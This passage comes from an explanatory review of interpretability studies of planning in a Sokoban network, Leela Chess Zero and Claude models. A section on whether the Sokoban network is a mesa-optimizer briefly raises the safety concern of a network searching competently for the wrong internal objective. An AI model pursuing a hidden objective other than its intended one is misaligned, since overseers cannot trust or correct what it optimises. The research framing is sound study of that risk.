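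To test this account, the researchers made the negative values at the dead end positive. The network no longer erased the path and instead extended it straight through the wall. They then repeated the edit on 512 levels, at moments when a path's value had dropped by more than half in a single step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases (± 5.0) for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% (± 3.3) for short-term ones. The researchers attributed the lower figure to negative values that serve other purposes in the short-term channels, such as settling competition between directions. They did not remove those cases and measure the rate again, so the evidence for backtracking is much stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

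### Choosing between two paths

Directions compete mainly in the short-term box channels. Each channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions at the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

In one specially built level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appear in the channels at first, with similar values at the box's square. Over the next two steps, the slightly stronger path suppresses the other. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both paths stayed active. Those kernels are therefore needed to eliminate the weaker path, at least in this level.

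The channels show that the network can represent several plans at the same time, although in this level the second path lasts only briefly. Taufeeque and colleagues had found no evidence of simultaneous plans in their 2024 paper.

The mechanism probably arises consistently across training runs. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found short-term and long-term path channels and plan-extension kernels in all four, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of them. In the main network, the pattern was present after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

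### Strengthening the weights on larger levels

This account also suggests why the network fails on long zig-zag corridors. Each extension passes on a slightly weaker value than the one before. Training boards were small, so the weights only had to be strong enough to carry the signal short distances. On a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level, a path faded out after 10 to 15 squares, and extra thinking time does not help once the signal is gone.

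Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. Because this edit changes weights rather than activations, it affects every path on every board without specifying any particular move. It increased the size of the largest zig-zag levels the network could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. It also let the network solve the dead-end level at 40 by 40, which it had previously failed at both that size and 30 by 30.

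An invented example shows why such a small change can have a large effect. If a path's value shrinks by 20% at each square, only 3.5% of it remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 reduces the loss to 4% per square, which leaves 54%. Multiplying them by 1.4 would make the value grow by 12% per square. The real network's gates limit such growth, but the network still becomes unstable. With a factor of 1.4, the path on the 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop and the values on other squares changed chaotically. Even a factor of 1.2 fails on much larger boards, where the path fades again.

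Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. Still, a change meant to counter the fading of paths made them longer and let the network solve levels it had failed before, which is good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

### How it differs from classical search

A classical search algorithm such as A* keeps a score for each partial path, equal to the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, and always extends the path with the lowest score. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues had already probed the network for such a score and failed to find one. The levels on which A* examined more positions were also not the ones on which the network needed more computation.

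The later paper offers a possible explanation. The values in the path channels resemble scores, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the larger value usually wins. But they do not measure path length, even though the agent loses points for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because path segments grow by only a few squares at a time, so a shorter path tends to connect first.

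The researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer path, which reached the target with the higher activation. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. A* would choose the shorter path in both cases. The network's choice depended on how much of each path remained to be filled in and how strong the activation was when it reached the target, not on the path's total length.

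How the network breaks ties also depends on its weights. In the level with two equally good paths, "down" had an advantage over "right" because the "down" channels strengthen themselves more. This bias is built into the comparison itself, so unlike the arbitrary tie-breaking a search algorithm may use, it could also affect choices between routes that are not equally good.

The description is incomplete. The researchers left 21 of the 96 channels unlabelled, and another 29 mix plan information from several directions. They cannot explain how the network decides which box to push next, or why it sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another, and then returns to the first. Shifting the agent's starting position by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. All the results come from one type of network playing one game, so another architecture might solve the same levels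 differently.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque's group has described the network as a mesa-optimizer since its early work on the network. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a blog post about the 2024 paper, presented the network as a clear example of a mesa-optimizer that other researchers could study. In the preprint of the path-channel paper, the group went further and answered "yes" to the question of whether there are agentic mesa-optimizers, meaning ones that act in an environment to reach a goal.

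Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract published at ICLR, where they describe a "planning-like" algorithm and part of a transition model and do not mention mesa-optimizers. But in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their ICLR presentation, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", though they credit it with only "sort of a value function".

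The evidence that the network performs search is reasonably strong. It starts several path segments, extends them using what it has learned about how boxes move, drops dead ends, and can represent two complete routes before selecting one. It does this on boards that were not used in training, including some much larger than the training boards.

The evidence for an objective is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires the system to contain an objective against which it scores its options. Taufeeque's group proposes that the path-channel values are a learned value function, and notes that it differs harmlessly from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. But the experiment with the 13-square and 7-square paths makes it hard to treat these values as scores for finished plans, because a path's value depends partly on how the network built it, and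 two routes with the same result can have different values.

Even if the network has the simpler objective of connecting boxes to targets by any path, that goal appears to be built into the weights that start paths at targets and boxes. The group's earlier maze network had a similar limitation, though it solved a much easier problem. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network that could connect any two points in a maze. According to the paper, it was technically a learned optimizer, but the range of goals it could pursue was too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

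The evidence therefore supports a limited form of learned search over path segments better than it supports a separate internal objective. Whether that makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on whether a race between paths counts as scoring them. The distinction between search and objective matters for the safety argument, which concerns a network that searches competently for the wrong thing. The evidence for a separate objective would be much stronger if an edit made this network push boxes to some other kind of square while it still extended paths and backed out of dead ends.

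## Patching future-move squares in Leela Chess Zero

The Sokoban networks run many times on the same level, so they can extend a path a few squares at a time, whereas the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) makes only one pass through its layers for each position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network still works out later moves before choosing the next one.

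They tested for what they call look-ahead, which is weaker than search. A network looks ahead if it represents particular moves it is likely to make later and uses those representations to choose its current move. It could do this along a single line of play without comparing that line with others.

### One position for each square

The full engine combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. The network's policy output guides which moves the search explores, and its value output estimates who will win. Jenner and colleagues turned the search off and took moves straight from the policy output. A slightly smaller version of the network, playing this way on the website Lichess, reached a rating above 2600, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

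The network learned from searches that an earlier model ran. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the policy's training target is the share of visits that the tree search gave to each move. The network therefore had to predict in one pass what a search would conclude. It could have learned to do this by looking ahead internally or by storing many tactical patterns.

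Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the 64 squares of the board, much as a language model has one for each token. Each square has its own residual stream of 768 numbers, and attention can move information between any two squares in either direction.

To score a move from a source square s to a target square t, the network takes the final activations of those two squares, passes each through a small MLP, and multiplies the results:

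logit(s → t) = A(h_s) · B(h_t)

A move's logit is computed directly from only its source and target squares, so the information that decides the move has to be on one or both of them by the last layer. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for BT4, a newer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. Across 1,000 random positions, the features that influenced the chosen move became increasingly concentrated on its source and target squares through the layers, and by layer 14 nearly all of their influence came from those squares.

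Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store *future* moves in the same way. If so, when a rook is going to land on h4 on the player's next turn, the activations at h4 should affect the choice of the current move, even though that move's logit is not computed directly from them. Each square has its own activations, so the researchers could test this by editing only those at h4.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

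A strong player can handle many positions by general principles, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where those principles would probably fail. They started with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They used only puzzles with at least three moves.

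They then compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a much weaker chess network with only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met all of these conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of them.
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the third move did not depend on a reply nobody could predict.

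About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The target square is g6 for the first and second moves and h4 for the third.

Sacrifices like this are common in the filtered set. The first two moves share a target square in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were also generally stronger in these puzzles than in the rest.

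Jenner and colleagues say they did not tune the thresholds on the results of their experiments. But in a blog post with the same title as the paper, Jenner writes that they started with ordinary tactical puzzles, got noisy results with often small effects, and only then decided to remove the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, which immediately made the results cleaner. He also reports that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions, though he calls this observation anecdotal. The results therefore apply to difficult tactical puzzles and are weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in a normal game.

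### The corrupted position

Activation patching also needs a second position to copy activations from. When the researchers used a random puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important because the two positions differed in many ways. They needed a small change to the original position that ruined the best move for a reason the weaker network would miss.

For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidate positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it lowered Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10%. They rejected it if it also lowered Little Demon 2's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, because the reason for Leela's drop was then probably obvious, such as a new pawn attacking the target square. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player,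 such as leaving the enemy queen open to capture. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

In the example, the corrupted position differs on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. A piece or pawn there blocks the rook's check, so White gives up the knight for nothing. The knight check and the pawn capture are still possible, so a network that processed only those moves would probably not change its move.

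Leela normally receives the previous seven positions along with the current one. Inventing a history for each corrupted position would have added further differences between the corrupted and uncorrupted inputs, so Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to play without history. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original.

### Patching one square at one layer

The researchers patched activations from the corrupted position into the run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. Leela finds the right move in the original run, so the experiment tests whether the information on a square is necessary for finding that move.

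They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move against all other moves combined.

| Square patched | In the example | Where its effect is largest | Average fall in log odds at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted square | h6 | Early layers | Plotted, no figure quoted |
| Target of the third move | h4 | Middle layers | 1.88 (± 0.04) |
| Target of the first move | g6 | Late layers | Plotted, no figure quoted |
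| Strongest of the other 61 squares | Varies | Much smaller effects | 0.55 (± 0.01) |

A fall of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, while a fall of 0.55 lowers it only to 37%. The comparison favours the other squares, because the researchers took the largest effect among the 61 in each puzzle and averaged these across puzzles. The third move's target square still had more than three times the effect.

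Two of the results follow from the network's design. The two inputs differ only at the corrupted square, so in the early layers any difference must come from there. The network computes the knight move's logit directly from the move's target square, g6, so that square has to matter in the late layers. But h4 is the same in both inputs, and the logit is not computed directly from it. Its importance in the middle layers suggests that the network combines information about the obstacle on h6 and the rook's later move to h4, then passes the result to g6.

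However, the patches changed the activations more on some squares than on others. On a square unrelated to the tactic, the activations from the two runs may be almost identical, so swapping them changes very little. The comparison shows where the network holds information about the corruption. But it does not show how much of the fall comes from the content of the patch, because it lacks random edits of equal size, which Bush and colleagues used as a control.

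The effect also varied widely around the average. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some puzzles showed basically no effect, even after filtering. When there was an effect, it was often large, and the probability of the best move fell from 50% or 60% to around 10%. Jenner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the change in the network's estimated probability of winning, but this is not an independent check because the value output shares most of its computation with the policy output.

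### Attention heads that link the moves

If information about the rook's move is at h4 in the middle layers and has to reach g6 by the end, some attention head must carry it there. The researchers patched the output of each of the network's 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

An attention head computes 64 × 64 weights, one for each pair of squares, which determine how much information each square takes from every other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

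Removing a single weight is a very precise intervention, since the network has about 1.5 million attention weights. But the effect was below that threshold in most puzzles, so the network must often move the information to the first move's square another way or do without it. The result also depends on the sacrifices, because in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves have different targets, removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the single one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else in those positions.

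They found a more widespread effect in what they call piece movement heads, where each square attends mainly to the squares that a particular piece could reach from it. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting attention patterns. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move, such as which squares a rook would attack from h4.

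To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would make that move. For a rook move from d4 to h4, they blocked everything leaving h4 in the rook heads except what went to d4. The network could still represent the move but, they reasoned, not what the rook would do once on h4. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that the move would have consequences to work out.

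The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The same edit had little effect in the heads for other pieces or on a random square. The network therefore depends on information about that particular piece on that particular square. This edit affected far more puzzles than the L12H12 edit, but it was also larger, changing more than 20 heads at once. Piece movement heads probably also do simpler things, such as finding which squares a piece attacks now.

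### Reading the third move

The patches show that the target of the third move matters, but not that the network represents the move itself. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a probe modelled on L12H12. An ordinary linear probe reads one activation vector at a time, whereas this one is bilinear, meaning that it compares the activations of two squares. Given the target t₁ of the first move, it scores every square y as a possible target of the third. With a constant term left out, its prediction is:

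P(y is the third move's target) = softmax over y of (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

The matrices U and V are learned from examples. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece will come from. The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

The probe identified the third move's target with 92% accuracy (± 1) after layer 12. The same type of probe reached 15% (± 2) on a copy of Leela with random weights, which shows that the probe is not computing the tactic itself. Guessing at random among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so even an untrained network preserves some useful information about the board. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test on 23,601 solved puzzles and found an accuracy of 90%.

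The high accuracy also reflects the choice of puzzles, because each one has a predictable reply and a single winning third move that Leela finds when it reaches that position. The mating square could also be just as easy to decode from a network that had memorised the knight sacrifice as a pattern as from one that had worked it out.

### The second move and the source squares

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply, which might also be expected to matter if Leela worked through the line move by move. They were unsure why, but suggested that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse. If the network failed to represent the pawn capturing the knight on g6, for example, the knight move would still seem good.

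In most of the puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, so a patch there affects both, which makes the second move's effect harder to test. In the puzzles where the two squares differ, patching the second move's target still had far less effect than patching the first's. Blocking the information that L12H12 carried from the third move's target to the second's also had less effect than blocking what it carried to the first's.

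Jenner and colleagues also aren't certain why the network stores so much more information on target squares than on source squares. The logit formula uses both, so it gives no reason to expect a difference. The original guess was only partly right. The target squares of the player's moves matter, but the source squares and the opponent's move matter much less. These differences make it unlikely that the network plays through the line as a human would, but they don't rule out look-ahead.

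### Look-ahead or a stored pattern

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that the network might not be looking ahead. It could have learned from many examples that the knight move to g6 is good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. It could then learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 that can retreat to h6 and block the check. This rule would also depend on whether h4 was available, so corrupting h4 would do just as much damage.

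On this view, the difference lies in how well the network handles new situations. A network relying on a stored pattern would still recommend the knight sacrifice if it had never seen a bishop block this checkmate. A network that followed the moves to the end could apply what it had learned about bishops and find that the attack fails. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* has no test of this kind. A reply to the paper, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), sets a similarly demanding standard. To meet it, the network must do what chess players call calculation, carrying out moves in the mind and evaluating the resulting position.

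Jenner answered that mechanisms can fall anywhere between memorising one arrangement of pieces and running a fully general algorithm, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. A rule might apply only to a king on h8, to any king trapped at the edge, or to any piece that can block any check. He thought the attention heads were the best evidence for a more general mechanism, because the same heads matter in many different positions.

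The commenter's objection is strong against the patching result, since Leela would need the information on h4 whether it was using a stored pattern or calculating a line. The objection is weaker against the attention-head result, because L12H12 links the first and third moves wherever they fall on the board, which would be surprising if each tactic had its own rule. But the network could still use that shared link to check the conditions of a learned pattern. The experiments therefore support the claim that Leela uses information about a specific future move, but they don't show whether it predicts and evaluates the position after that move.

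### Lowering a move and installing another

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers wrote a new route into the network and the agent followed it, whereas the Leela patches only remove information. Copying the activation at h4 from the corrupted run makes the network less likely to play the knight to g6, but doesn't specify a replacement move. The drop in log odds doesn't show what the network would play instead either, because it is the same whether the lost probability goes to one sensible alternative or spreads over 30 poor moves.

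A closer parallel would be to use the probe to write a different third move into the activations and check whether the first move changes to prepare for it. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said they had no result of that kind, although the probe can predict the third move from the activations. Subtracting the probe's direction often made the network play worse, but random changes to the activations did about as much harm.

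Lin and colleagues made a more specific edit in BT4. In their position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because no black rook defends that square. They found a feature that marks squares defended by an opposing rook. It was active on the neighbouring square g7, and they copied its activation to h7. The probability of the queen capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and several later features that represent the queen's attack on h7 switched off. The researchers knew what the inserted feature meant and could predict the direction of the change, whereas patching a whole square replaces everything its activation encodes.

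Removing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 also raised the probability of the same queen capture, from 28.8% to 90.6%, almost as much as taking the pawn off the board (91.7%). However, both edits changed how the network represented the current position, and neither gave it a different future move to prepare for. Both were also made in a single position, where the winning move ends the game immediately.

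Filan proposed a test that would come closer. In a puzzle with two routes to checkmate, one by a knight and one by a rook, a researcher could edit the activations to represent the knight's final move as impossible, then check whether the network switched to the rook. Jenner's team had briefly tried something similar on a few puzzles with two winning first moves. The network still rated the position as winning when they intervened on either move alone, but not when they intervened on both. The team never published this or turned it into a systematic experiment. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead.

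## Changing the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Leela patches only removed information about a future move. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the word that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, planned to use at the end of a line of verse. The model then wrote a different line leading up to the new word.

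The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense after a line about a carrot. The model could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to its ending and finding a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan.

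Even a model that writes one token at a time can benefit from planning, because the right next token often depends on a later one. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, gave the example of naming a person who studies the stars. The answer begins with "An", but the model has a basis for choosing "An" over "A" only if it already represents "astronomer". In a rhyming poem, the words of a whole line similarly depend on the rhyme at its end.

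### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

To look for a plan, Lindsey and colleagues first needed interpretable features. They obtained them with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a trained replacement for the model's MLP layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. At each layer ℓ, the CLT reads the residual stream x_ℓ and computes a list of feature activations:

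a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

The matrix W_ℓ is learned, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The CLT then uses the features to reconstruct the output of the MLP at that layer. A per-layer transcoder would use only the features of layer ℓ, whereas a CLT adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Training adjusts W and D to bring ŷ_ℓ close to the real MLP output, while a penalty keeps most features at zero. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it.

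An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another on a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct. The graph takes the attention patterns from the original run and holds them fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature s has activation a_s and connects to feature t with weight w, the edge between them has this strength:

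A(s → t) = a_s · w

The values of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. In an invented example, a feature for the sound "it" with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to a "rabbit" feature, and a feature for carrots with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6. If the threshold is 1.2, the "rabbit" feature becomes active only when both are present. Researchers trace the strong edges backwards from the output word, drop nodes that have little effect, and group similar features by hand.

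The graph describes the replacement model, which can produce the same output as the real model through different steps. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated their graphs as hypotheses and tested them by editing the real model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring what the edits did.

### Two words at the line break

Tracing back from "rabbit", the researchers found an important part of the circuit on the newline token, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to combine rhyme and meaning at the end of that line. Features on the "it" of "grab it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token. Those features had positive edges to others, on the last token before the rhyme, that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

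The graph also contained features for parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that "grab" shares with both candidates. So the model had two suitable endings active before it wrote the first word of the line.

### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. Ablation would only remove the feature's support for a word, whereas a negative value also pushes the model away from that word.

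By itself, the switch to "habit" is weak evidence of planning. Few English words rhyme with "grab it", so an improvising model that could not use "rabbit" would probably end on "habit" too.

The second edit is harder to explain that way. In a separate poem, the researchers had found a "green" feature that responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings, and played the same role as the "rabbit" features here. They suppressed the original plan, injected the "green" feature at the newline, and let the model write the line again. The new line made sense and ended in "green", although "green" does not rhyme with "grab it". For each edit, they estimated the probabilities of the final words from 500 sampled lines.

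Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, they presumably tried both words in each poem, which would make 35 successes in 50 attempts. They give these examples of successes:

| First line | Unedited second line | "Rabbit" injected | "Green" injected |
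|---|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the peaceful night | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
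| There once was a bot named Claude, | Whose responses were never flawed | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

One of these lines ends in "hare", so the count of successes may include close synonyms. Chance still cannot explain the result, because a line of verse can end in thousands of words, whereas the Sokoban shortcut levels offered only two routes. An edit that merely disturbed the model would almost never make a poem about boxes of books end in "green".

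### Moving the edit to other tokens

If the model plans the rhyme at the newline, the same edit should fail at other tokens. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the carrot poem by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at each token in turn, then measuring the probability of a different final word. Only the edit at the newline had an effect.

The edit to the "green" feature worked at the newline, several words before the end of the line, which suggests that the model retrieves the rhyme word from the newline when it needs it. If the feature simply raised the score of "green" as the next word, the edit should have worked best immediately before the end of the line, where the path to the output is shortest. By contrast, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that a similar edit in small open-weight models worked only at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme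 word.

The sweep is less conclusive about the other tokens. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only on the newline, so there was no plan to suppress at any other position. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed during their edits. If the sweep did the same, an edit on an earlier token could affect the final word only as far as later tokens already attended to that token. The sweep would then show where the model normally stores the word, but not whether it could have used a plan stored somewhere else. The sweep also covers only one poem.

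### The words before the rhyme

To show that the stored rhyme guides the line, an edit to it has to change the words that come before the rhyme. If only the final word changes, the model might have stored the rhyme at the newline, written the rest of the line without using it, and retrieved it at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore made a second attribution graph, this time for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features on the newline promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a", and the comparison features promoted "like". A comparison lets the line end with an animal even though its subject is hunger. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead.

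The model plans backward as well as forward here, because it selects an intermediate step that leads to the planned word. This is stronger evidence of planning than the change in the final word, because editing the plan for one output changes a different, earlier output, as at the corridor entrance in Sokoban.

A simpler explanation, that the injected feature makes the whole line about its topic, does not by itself account for "green" appearing at the end, since the word could appear anywhere in the line. It does fit some of the sample lines, since a line about green would naturally mention a meadow. "Hare" also suggests that the "rabbit" feature carries the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

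The grammar of the sample lines also changes to suit the new ending. Three of the four "rabbit" lines end with a comparison, which can take a noun as its last word, while three of the four "green" lines put another adjective and "and" before the final word. The comparison features could plausibly produce the first pattern. But these samples are selected successes, and the 70% figure covers only how lines end. The most important part of the result is how often the earlier words change to prepare for the new ending, and Lindsey and colleagues give no comparable figure for that.

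### How much the method can see

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may lack features for the other planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The injection test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because injecting a word can give the model a plan in a poem where it had none. The 70% measures how often the model uses a word that researchers supply, not how often it chooses one in advance.

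Jacopin points out that Lindsey and colleagues do not document how strongly they steered. In another experiment in the same paper, they had to use six times the features' natural activation to make the model answer with a synonym instead of an antonym. If "green" needed a similar boost, the result would still show that the model can write towards a word represented at the newline, but it would be weaker evidence of how heavily the model relies on such words in ordinary verse.

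The CLT captures only part of the computation. Its normalised reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. The attribution graphs also leave out how the model forms its attention patterns, so they cannot explain why the end of the line attends to the newline. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

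A CLT can also misrepresent the steps it does capture. Because its features write directly to many later layers, it tends to replace long chains of computation with short ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit, where the CLT could reproduce the behaviour while turning a multi-step circuit into a sum of single steps. The path from rhyme sound to candidate word to output may therefore be simpler in the graph than in Claude. This affects the explanation of the edits more than their results, since the researchers observed the altered lines in Claude itself.

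Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same system, because both the model and the CLT are proprietary. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) says the finding remains a single-lab observation until others reproduce it on independently trained models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), who tested open-weight models with simpler methods, describe the Claude study as qualitative.

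### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, without using a CLT. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of Opus 4.6's activation at the newline in the carrot couplet mentioned rabbits and habits.

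The researchers rewrote this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and took the difference, Δ, as a steering vector. They added it to the residual stream h at the newline only, scaled to a chosen fraction α of the length of h:

h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

One edited line reads "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have edited the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the second model may have reconstructed it imperfectly.

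The finding that a word at the newline affects the ending therefore does not depend on one model or on CLT features. The new experiment is weaker evidence about the rest of the line, since its example keeps "His hunger was like a" and changes only the last two words. "Mouse" fits the comparison as well as "rabbit" does, so the edit created little need for a different beginning.

### A planned word or a choice between words

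These experiments show that a word represented at the newline can determine how the line ends and, at least in the cases Lindsey and colleagues examined, influence the words leading up to that ending. They do not show how the model selected that word. Lindsey and colleagues go further and write that the model considers multiple alternatives, which they count as one of the signs of planning.

We would expect two active candidates if the model were searching, but also if it were only associating words. A feature for words ending in "it" could activate every common word with that sound, and the context could strengthen "rabbit" because rabbits eat carrots. The strongest candidate would then shape the line. If researchers suppressed it, the next strongest would shape the line instead, as "habit" did. The model would not have to predict what line each word would lead to, or compare the two lines.

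Researchers could observe two paths competing in the Sokoban network, but the published evidence on the couplet contains no sign that the model constructed a line ending in "habit" and then discarded it for one ending in "rabbit".

The injected "green" also raises doubt about whether the model searches among candidate endings. A search that selected endings by rhyme should have rejected "green", which didn't rhyme, yet the model wrote a sensible line leading to it. Perhaps the model checks for rhyme only when it forms the candidates, before the point where the researchers intervened, or perhaps the edit was strong enough to override a later check. It is hard to tell which without knowing the steering strength.

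## Testing whether a planned word shapes the words before it

When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku, they counted how often the line ended in the new word, but not how often the earlier words changed to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, made that effect on the earlier words a requirement. They count a language model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

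- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word, at some point beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that permits the word.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would satisfy the forward condition. But a model can write "is" without representing which city comes next, so the representation probably doesn't affect the choice of "is".

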